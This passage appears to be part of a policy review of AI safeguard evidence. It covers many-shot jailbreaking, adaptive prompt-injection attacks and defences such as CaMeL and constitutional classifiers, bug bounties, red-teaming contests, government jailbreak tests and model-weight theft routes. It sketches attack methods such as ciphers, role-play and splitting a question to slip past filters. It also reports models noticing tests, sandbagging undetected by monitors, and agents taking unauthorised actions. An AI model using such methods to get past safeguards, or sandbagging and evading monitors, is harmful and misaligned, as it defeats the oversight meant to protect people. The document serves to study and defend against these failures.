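The likely reason is that the attack uses an ability that providers want their models to have, called in-context learning. For example, a model that reads several English words with their French translations will translate the next word without being told to. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks, such as logic and trivia questions. Larger versions of Claude 2.0 learned faster from examples and were also easier to jailbreak this way. The similar curves support the explanation that the attack works through in-context learning, but don't prove it. If it does, a provider that suppresses this mechanism to stop the attack may also make the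 model worse at learning from a customer's examples.

### Defences against many-shot attacks

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) notes that limiting the context window would stop the attack entirely, but customers would lose the benefit of long prompts. Fine-tuning Claude to refuse prompts that looked like the attack only delayed it, and harmful answers returned once the prompt contained more examples. Classifying and modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

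Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, were more optimistic about fine-tuning. (Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 paper.) They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on about 4,000 conversations, some harmless and others many-shot attacks that ended with a proper refusal. They also removed the role markers that an attacker can use to make the examples look like a real conversation. Together, the two measures greatly flattened the curve, and on some test sets they removed the rise altogether. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before.

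The fine-tuned model could hold at most about 48 examples, however, and the 2024 experiments had found that attacks worked again with longer prompts. For one test set, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the model would start to fail at about 256 examples if its context window were four times as long. Results from small models may also not apply to large ones. *PANDAS* (2025) reports that adding examples did not always make an attack more successful on models of this size, perhaps because they make less use of a long context.

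Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, examined how two small models internally represented a harmful request as the number of harmful examples in the prompt increased. With one example, the representation lay among those of other harmful requests, and the model refused. The representation moved with each increase in the number of examples, and at 16 it lay among those of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues interpret the attack as temporary fine-tuning, in which harmful examples in the prompt have roughly the same effect as training on them, although the weights never change. Their derivation is an approximation that holds only when the examples have a small effect, although they describe the result as proved.

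Their defence adds one fixed example of a refusal after the user's request. They tested it on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as well as the small models, and report that substantially fewer attacks succeeded. An attacker who learned the fixed example could try to design prompts that counteract it.

The plain attack no longer seems to work on OpenAI's recent models. It had already failed on GPT-5.4. He and Li (2026) report in *For Research Purpose Only* that prompts with 256 examples scored 0% on GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI's API filters blocked them, so it is unclear whether the model itself would have refused. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Overflow* that attacks can get past a filter that reads less text at a time than the model does.

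### Attackers who know the defence

Many researchers test a new defence against a fixed collection of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead tested 12 published defences against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. The reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

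The automated attacks all work in a loop. A program proposes prompts, scores the results, and uses the most promising prompts to produce the next batch. In one version a language model suggests the changes, and in another the attacking model's weights change as it learns which prompts work. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online contest.

Two of the defences add something to the prompt. Spotlighting marks off untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One kind of attack presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to finish before it could do what the user asked. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against that, because the attacker's goal still looks like part of the request.

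Defences that retrain the model did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 96% of the time. Adapted attacks also got past Circuit Breakers, a training method aimed at jailbreaks, every time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also gave little protection against new ones. Training in that field helped when it generated new attacks against the model as it learned.

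Three of the four filters that look for injected instructions let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Many successful injections looked like routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because they stop unsophisticated attackers and take few resources to run.

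The attackers in this study had plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests their search program received the filter's confidence score after each try. Many real attackers lack these advantages, so the 90% figures are a poor forecast of what an ordinary criminal would achieve. They do show that the original near-zero figures were weak evidence of safety against a capable attacker. A provider that only replayed old attacks on Meta SecAlign would have reported 2%, and would have tested with less skill than the Code of Practice expects.

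Even when attackers do not adapt to the defence, the measured success rate depends on the test set. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% of the time on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks.

*AutoDojo* (2026) provides a repeatable test of adaptive attacks. A language model rewrites each injection over six rounds, with feedback only on whether the last version worked. This attack succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent, compared with 23.1% for the best earlier automated attack given the same number of tries. It succeeded 28.0% of the time against PIGuard, well below the 71% in Nasr and colleagues' study, where the attacker had more information. Researchers can use a benchmark like this to compare defences against the same attacker, but a defence that passes may still fail against a better one.

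People did better than the programs. On a selected set of cases, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants together succeeded on all of them. The comparison favours the contestants, since only one of several hundred had to succeed in each case.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed instruction-hierarchy training in 2024. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, describes a newer version that ranks the roles in the same order as gpt-oss.

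Under Guo and colleagues' definition of the rule, the model starts with all possible responses and keeps only those that obey the system's instructions. It then narrows these down with the developer's instructions, and so on down the ranking. If obeying a lower-ranked instruction would leave no response at all, the model ignores that instruction. Suppose the system prompt forbids the model to reveal a PIN. The model still replies in French if a user asks it to, because a French reply can leave out the PIN, but it refuses a request for the PIN itself.

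During training, an attacking model without safety training writes a message that conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, tries it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it. The attacks therefore get harder as the model improves. Short programs grade the answers, for instance by checking whether the PIN appears, so the model cannot succeed by fooling a judge. Some tasks only look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system prompt describes as not confidential. Refusing these tasks counts as a failure, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

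Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in this way. Across 16 tests, the model followed the higher-ranked instruction in 94.1% of cases, up from 84.1% before the training. Against people who adapted their attacks, that share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

The model's score on difficult science questions did not change, but its chat answers got slightly worse. It beat o1, an older OpenAI model, in 71% of comparisons before training and 66% afterwards. It did not get better at handling conflicts between system and developer instructions.

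This is a large gain for a small loss, and testing with human attackers makes the result more convincing than a test on fixed prompts would. The attackers still got past the trained model in almost 12% of cases. That rate may be tolerable for a homework chatbot, but it is too high for an agent that can make payments and has no other protection.

### Nine configurations under sustained attack

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested how long common defences last. They put three secrets, including an access token, in a system prompt. An attacking model then tried to extract them, sending ten prompts a round for up to 500 rounds and building on earlier prompts that had partly worked. Both attacker and defender ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The researchers tested nine configurations, including one with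 no defence.

Each reply got a score between 0 and 1, with 0.3 for each secret it contained and small amounts for fragments of the other instructions. The table gives the round in which the attacker first scored at least 0.9, which normally means all three secrets:

| Defence | Round of the first near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Filters on the user's input | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
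| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| A statement that the system prompt has priority | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Filter on the model's output | None in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | None in 500 rounds |

A short test would have been badly misleading, because most campaigns made almost no progress for a long time and then suddenly produced a near-complete leak. After 25 rounds, only one attack in 250 had got anything past the defence with rules at both ends, and that was a fragment.

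The fourth defence in the table is only a sentence in the prompt, so its failure is weak evidence about models that have had instruction-hierarchy training like Guo and colleagues'.

Deep and colleagues conclude that only a check outside the model can be trusted, and they report that no secrets leaked through their output filter in 15,000 attacks. But the filter blocks only replies that contain text from the system prompt, and the scoring program also looks for exact text. If the model had spelled out a secret letter by letter, both would have missed it. This shared blind spot, which the researchers acknowledge, makes the result much weaker evidence that the filter works. The researchers also work with Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

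They also removed the output filter and kept all the other defences together. In that test, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted part of a secret, but none extracted a complete one. Each of those defences had failed on its own, so combining imperfect defences can evidently work much better than using any one of them, at least for 500 rounds.

An output filter of this kind needs a list of what to block, which a developer can write when the secrets are three passwords. No one can list every sentence that might help someone build a weapon, so a filter for that purpose has to classify text by its meaning, usually with another model that an attacker can try to fool.

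Deep and colleagues also ran the attack on three models with their normal safety settings and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak, a reply with all three secrets. But each model attacked itself, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a weaker attacker.

### CaMeL: separating commands from data

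Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is a defence for agents based on the idea of confining the damage. It is built on the assumption that hostile text will sometimes fool a model, and it uses ordinary software to control what happens next. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting.

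1. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the channel's messages.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The software stores the address with a label recording where it came from and who may see it.
5. Before the message goes out, a policy written in ordinary code checks the label and allows or blocks the action.

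Hostile text in the channel can't add a step to the program, but it could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL adds the labels so that the policy can block messages to addresses found in a channel where anyone can write.

But Bob's real address comes from the same channel, so the policy blocks the honest task as well. Many useful tasks have this problem, and it shows in the results. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, ran CaMeL and several other defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

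| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Spotlighting | 49.2% | 81.7% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 44.6% | 87.6% |
| Filter that detects injections | 9.5% | 40.1% |
| Progent, which limits tool use to suit the task | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |

CaMeL stopped all but about one of the 629 attacks, but the agent completed less than half as many tasks as it did with no defence. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and the agent completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026), using the smaller GPT-4o-mini, reports an attack success rate of 0% and a task completion rate of about 30%. All these figures come from papers that present rival systems, so they may be biased against CaMeL, but the rates are very similar.

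These results are hard to reconcile with *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. The difference may partly depend on whether CaMeL's policies are switched on. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with its policies enforced. Randori, a rival defence that lets developers approve particular uses of untrusted data, completed roughly twice as many. Hempel and colleagues also ran every defence without a person to approve blocked actions. In a real product, the assistant could show the user Bob's address and ask whether to send the message. This would allow some blocked tasks to be completed, although users who get many such questions may start approving them without reading.

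### Successors to CaMeL

Several 2026 projects extend CaMeL to new settings. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapts it to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The first model writes a plan with branches for what might appear, and a separate model reads the screenshots. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to groups of agents that pass work to each other. Most of the loss in usefulness comes from protecting a single agent, and protecting the whole group generally reduces usefulness only slightly further.

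Nikolaou and colleagues' own system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any of it runs, whereas CaMeL checks each action only when the agent is about to take it. For example, a company's rules may let its security agent disconnect a computer from the network only with approval. Under CaMeL, the agent might do a long analysis before a check at the last step shows that nobody has given approval. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a formal model, checks every possible path through it, and sends any path that breaks a rule back to the first language model for repair. It can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every ticket it opens. The formal model deliberately treats loops conservatively, so CaMeLoT will sometimes reject a safe plan.

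KAIROS tries to recover the lost usefulness by postponing difficult decisions. For example, an online guide might tell a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the programmer saves a version of the code. The script could be an attack, but many legitimate projects do this, so blocking it would be a nuisance. KAIROS lets the agent continue working on a private copy of the files. If the script then tries to send out a secret key, KAIROS blocks the attempt and discards the script. Fixed rules decide most actions, and another language model decides the doubtful ones once more evidence is available.

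When Hempel and colleagues had their defence refuse every doubtful action instead of waiting, the attack success rate hardly changed, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, close to CaMeL's 38.0%.

Open-ended tasks are harder for all these designs. CaMeL writes its program before it starts, so Hempel and colleagues left it out of their test on AgentDyn, where the agent must work out what to do as it goes. Progent and KAIROS each allowed 1.7% of attacks there, but Progent completed only 6.7% of the ordinary tasks, while KAIROS completed 51.7%, close to the 53.3% of an undefended agent. Under attack, however, KAIROS completed 37.1% of the tasks and the undefended agent 55.5%, partly because later steps depended on actions that KAIROS was still holding back.

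Hempel and colleagues also tested KAIROS with AutoDojo's adaptive attacker, which succeeded in 8.8% of cases. They treat this as a lower bound because the attacker's only feedback was whether each attempt had worked. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions. The model that decides doubtful cases treated the attacker's text in the document as authorised by the user.

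## Tests by human attackers and government institutes

People were the strongest attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues, and providers and governments now pay people to attack commercial models. Attacking a model on the defender's behalf is called red-teaming. Human testers can be very persistent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that one method of getting past Anthropic's filters took 100 hours to find. Testers also disguise their requests, for example by turning a chemistry question into a riddle whose answer looks innocent to anyone who hasn't read the riddle. A tester who is a biologist can judge whether a detailed answer would work in a laboratory, while an automated judge may only check that the expected details are there.

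### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers filter a model's input and output. Anthropic built them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on most harmful requests in a field (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). A novice who wants to make a weapon needs correct, detailed answers to a long series of questions, and a universal jailbreak could get the model to give all of them.

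The training has four steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
2. A model without refusal training writes questions and answers for every category on the list.
3. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
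4. Two further language models learn from the examples, and from a pool of ordinary harmless text, to tell forbidden content from permitted content.

One of the two trained models checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the main model generates it. After each token, the second model estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful and cuts the answer off if the estimate gets too high. If a new danger appears, staff can change the list and generate new training data.

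Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web article on the same work, reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the filters and 4.4% with them. These prompts did not adapt to the defence as a determined attacker would, so Anthropic also recruited human attackers.

### The bug bounty and the public challenge

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic ran one on a prototype of the filters through the company HackerOne, inviting 405 of 800 applicants. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 people actively took part and spent about 4,720 hours in total (plausible range roughly 3,200 to 7,400). Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer all ten. An answer counted if its score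 for detail was at least half that of an answer from a model without safeguards.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the graders required full detail, no report answered more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

Many of the best reports relied more on exploiting the grading than on defeating the filters. The grader gave points for expected details, so a very long answer full of loosely related chemistry could score well. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a fault that a test of the output filter alone would have missed, in which the service kept sending up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged the answer.

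Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that got answers to only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues defend the goal by pointing to the number of steps in making a weapon. In a rough model based on their most successful tester, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This is a good argument about novices who need help throughout, but a partial jailbreak may be enough for a trained chemist who is stuck on one step.

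In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a borderline case that required feeding the model parts of an answer. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless-sounding code words for chemicals. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day and paid the four people $55,000 in total, so the money, as well as the extra time, may have contributed to the late successes.

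Anthropic points out that the challenge made attacks easier in two ways. A grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal might have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated suspicious users and closed gaps in the filters. Both points are fair, but an attacker with chemistry training could judge many answers without a grader.

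### What the filters cost, and the later versions

The prototype that had a clean result in the bug bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. A later version, which was not the one tested in that bounty, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations in a sample of 5,000) and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

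Cunningham and colleagues then found two weaknesses in the design. An attacker could get past the input filter by scattering pieces of a harmful question through a long harmless text and having the model reassemble them. An attacker could also have the model answer in a code that the output filter could not interpret without the question. These disguises make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on difficult science questions, but 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Because the loss varies so much, attackers can probably find disguises that weaken the model less.

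Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It needed 50% more computing power than the two separate filters, so the next version had two stages. A filter that needed less computing power screened every exchange and passed suspicious ones to a better filter.

The production version, from the turn of 2026, replaces the cheap filter with a linear probe. While the main model works, it produces lists of numbers at every layer. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. The main model has to calculate the numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the final score is:

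final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that answers more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
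| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the production version adds roughly 1% to computing in total. It also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from the 0.38% published in 2025 to 0.05%. The drop is just under a third when the comparison is with the rebuilt version of the older design in the table.

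The evidence on security is weaker than it appears in the table. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Testers found 8 in 993,000 attempts on the three newer designs combined, compared with about 19 expected at the first design's rate. Chance probably doesn't explain that difference, but Anthropic changed the questions and the payment rules between some of the tests, which may have contributed to it.

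### The agent red-teaming contest

Anthropic's testers attacked a chatbot, while a public contest in March and April 2025 covered agents. Gray Swan, a company that hosts such contests online, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario, the attacker tries to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. In another, a shopping agent has information that the user is 14 and must not buy the user a gun.

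More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or 3.4% of the total, and contestants got every model to show every type of forbidden behaviour. The published success rate is 12.7% because the organisers divided by user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. Direct attacks through the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect prompt injections in 27.1%. The gap was widest when the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action, where direct attacks succeeded in 4.2% of sessions and indirect ones in 36.8%. Contestants could choose their method, so this was not a controlled comparison, but a gap that large fits the theory that models do not firmly separate instructions from data.

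Many attacks also worked on models they had not been written for. Attacks that broke the more robust models tended to break the weaker ones too, and models from the same provider often shared weaknesses. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks elicited 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they elicited nearly all of them from most models. A provider that hears of a successful attack on a competitor's model therefore has good reason to test it on its own models.

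More capable models were not reliably safer. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from the contest, and finds that capability accounts for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the differences in safeguards to how much effort companies put into them.

A later contest tested only indirect injection and required contestants to hide the attack from the user. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped to analyse it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people against 13 models, with at least one successful attack against each model. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI again found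 that attacks that worked on robust models also worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round.

The contest is now a recurring event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a separate three-week bug bounty on agents running in real products.

### How long an expert needs

UK AISI also measures how long its own specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. By the end of 2025, they had found one in every system they had tested. In tests of safeguards against biological misuse on two models released six months apart, the time rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The testers broke the earlier model with a publicly known method but had to develop a new one for the later model. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

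Progress was uneven, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. Even on the best-defended models, requests outside biology often got through much more easily than those about biology. Testers broke open-weight models quickly.

The institute's results from 2026 concern jailbreaks that get models to help with cyberattacks. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. For GPT-5.6, the testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch, some within hours, according to the security site Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. The jailbroken model appeared to keep its full hacking ability, unlike Claude under the disguises that Cunningham and colleagues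 tested. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

The six-hour result for GPT-5.5 shows that a skilled team could still break a leading model's cyber safeguards within a working day in 2026. It is not evidence that safeguards have weakened since the seven-hour result, because that test was about biology, not hacking. OpenAI has since reported that, in its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this does not measure how long an expert would need to break the safeguards.

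CAISI has run similar tests on agents. It had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version and found new vulnerabilities, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). In separate experiments on what it calls agent hijacking, CAISI concluded that testers should adapt their attacks to each system and try each attack more than once. It also found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones, and in some cases got the DeepSeek models to send phishing emails or run malware.

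### Do these tests count as independent evaluation?

The EU's Code of Practice generally requires testing by independent outsiders. The three kinds of human test meet that standard to different degrees:

| Test | Who pays | What the testers can use | Who judges success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bug bounty | Anthropic | The guarded model and a description of its filters | Anthropic's automated grader |
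| Gray Swan's 2025 contest | UK AISI, providers and other sponsors | Anonymised models with simulated tools | An automated judge, with human experts on appeal |
| UK AISI's own tests | The British government | Whatever the provider agrees to share | The institute |

Bounty hunters earn more when they find more, so they have no financial reason to go easy on the provider. But Anthropic chose the questions, set the pass mark, kept the logs and decided what to publish, so a bounty alone would be a poor substitute for the evaluation the Code calls for.

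Gray Swan's contest gave no single provider that much control, and it included several unreleased models. But it tested behaviour in set scenarios, and a provider could not learn from it whether its model would help with a particular weapon. UK AISI is the most financially independent of the three, but it works with companies by agreement and cannot require them to provide a model.

Pay also limits what the tests can show. The bug bounty's $95,000 came to about $20 per estimated hour, and pay in the public challenge came to about $15. In the agent contest, the ten highest-ranked contestants won about $53,700 of the $171,800 in prizes, according to a Gray Swan results page, and the best paid of them got $9,262. Someone with the skill to break a well-defended model can probably earn more elsewhere, and a state or a criminal group could pay more. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their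 testers might have found stronger attacks with a better incentive.

The Code's example of 20 business days would give one tester 160 working hours, minus time for preparation and analysis. That is plenty for jailbreaks that take six or seven hours, but only just enough for one that takes 100. A deadline can also change a test's result. Anthropic's public challenge would have recorded no complete success if it had ended after five days.

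### How much access testers should have

OpenAI says it let UK AISI test its biological safeguards and gave the institute prototypes of them, versions of the model with some restrictions removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off particular safeguards during testing, which lets testers examine each layer separately. An outsider without this access would know only that something had blocked the request. UK AISI says its work on biology with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities.

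Providers have reasons to share less with outside testers. Misusers want a model without refusals, so providers have to protect every copy or account outside the company. Details of the filters would help attackers as well as testers, and Sharma and colleagues left some out of their paper for that reason. Deep access also takes work, and OpenAI had to adapt its systems for UK AISI. Testers' own security is also a reasonable worry. In 2026, AI agents in one of the institute's cyber tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and the institute has since tightened the security of its test environment.

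A provider could also object that real attackers can't read a monitor's reasoning, so a jailbreak that depended on it would exaggerate the danger. The main reason to give testers access is that they usually have only days or weeks before release, while a criminal can keep trying for months afterward. OpenAI says it shared the monitors' reasoning so that the institute could find vulnerabilities more efficiently. Secrecy is a much stronger reason not to publish a method than not to share it with a vetted team. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tests from the public, and a provider can require other evaluators to do the same while still giving them the model.

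Access to the finished product also matters. After the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times. The institute's result therefore applies to an earlier version, and the institute could not verify how well the safeguards released to customers worked.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no case in which a model reasoned openly about underperforming on purpose, but in a few cases models noted that they were being evaluated and acted differently. The test environment can also reveal who is running the test. In an experiment published in April 2026, an agent inside one of the institute's closed environments identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it.

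The search of past records relied on the models' written reasoning, which may be getting less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform in tests, could do so without the monitors detecting it. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors in these tests, so the results show that it can do so but not whether it tends to without such instructions.

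When a model recognizes that it is being tested, its good results become more doubtful than its bad ones. If it gives a tester forbidden instructions, the safeguards have failed, whether or not it detected the test. A refusal is weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because the same model might comply with an ordinary user. Underperformance would do the most harm in tests of dangerous abilities, because the provider could place the model in too low a risk tier and release it with too few safeguards.

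### What a failure to break a model proves

Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts against Anthropic's two-stage filter, and none found a universal jailbreak. Expert testers working outside the bounty then found several, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result was therefore a misleading guide to what more capable attackers could do, though it was accurate for the people who took part.

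Testers have spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak. An attacker with similar skills, tools and motivation would therefore probably need a long time to find one. This result is useful for a risk scenario involving a lone amateur, but much less so for one involving a well-funded team. OpenAI now reports some of its automated jailbreak tests in a way that shows this limit. A model passes at a given number of attempts only if it withstands all of them.

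Even a reliable estimate of the effort a jailbreak takes may not stay accurate. The 10-minute jailbreak in UK AISI's comparison was quick because someone had already published the method. Once a jailbreak that took an expert seven hours is posted on a forum, a novice can copy it in minutes, and protection then depends on how soon the provider notices and blocks it.

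## Expert assessments of model theft and the security measures they support

A provider can block a jailbreak it knows about, but its updates do not reach stolen copies of the model's weights. A thief can also remove the safeguards and distribute more copies.

The most detailed study of how to prevent model theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million in computing, but RAND estimated that running a stolen frontier model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need to know how the model's layers fit together, which the weights may reveal. RAND counted one clear leak of a leading model and a second, more debatable one, neither of which could be undone. The models came from Meta and Mistral.

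Most of the evidence on model theft is expert judgement, because two leaks are too few to estimate how likely a theft is and researchers cannot run controlled experiments with foreign intelligence services.

### How RAND assessed the threat

RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, six government security specialists and two experts on insider threats. It then compiled a list of ways to gain access to a model's weights. It included a method if it found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that were not public.

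RAND identified 38 attack routes in nine groups. Many are familiar, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords and a forgotten copy on a badly protected machine. Others include bribing an employee, getting a spy hired, tampering with a supplier's equipment and seizing the building by force. Some are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

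The experts scored each route to stealing a model from 1 to 5, based on how likely a single operation using that route was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND showed them draft scores, invited objections and held workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the final scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. A company can use the scores to decide what to defend against first, but not to estimate the probability that someone will steal its model.

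Experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely on break-ins, spying and compromised suppliers. Most considered the uncertainty about AI-specific attacks large. RAND also warned that its scores for states might be too low, because many of the national security experts said most advanced state operations they knew of had never become public.

### Five security levels

RAND defined five security levels according to the kind of attacker each should usually stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

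| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some training, for several days | $1,000 | Multi-factor login, basic encryption |
| 2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, all copies monitored |
| 3 | Ten professionals, for several months, or an insider | $1 million | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
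| 4 | 100 specialists with state support, for a year | $10 million | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with state support, for years | $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network |

A company can't make up for a security gap in one area by spending more in another. Strong encryption of a model's main copy doesn't stop a thief from taking a second copy that a researcher left unencrypted.

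The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few tens at most, and others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. These disagreements matter for regulation because respected experts could oppose a supervisor's demand for level 4 as either excessive or useless.

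### Updates from 2025 and 2026

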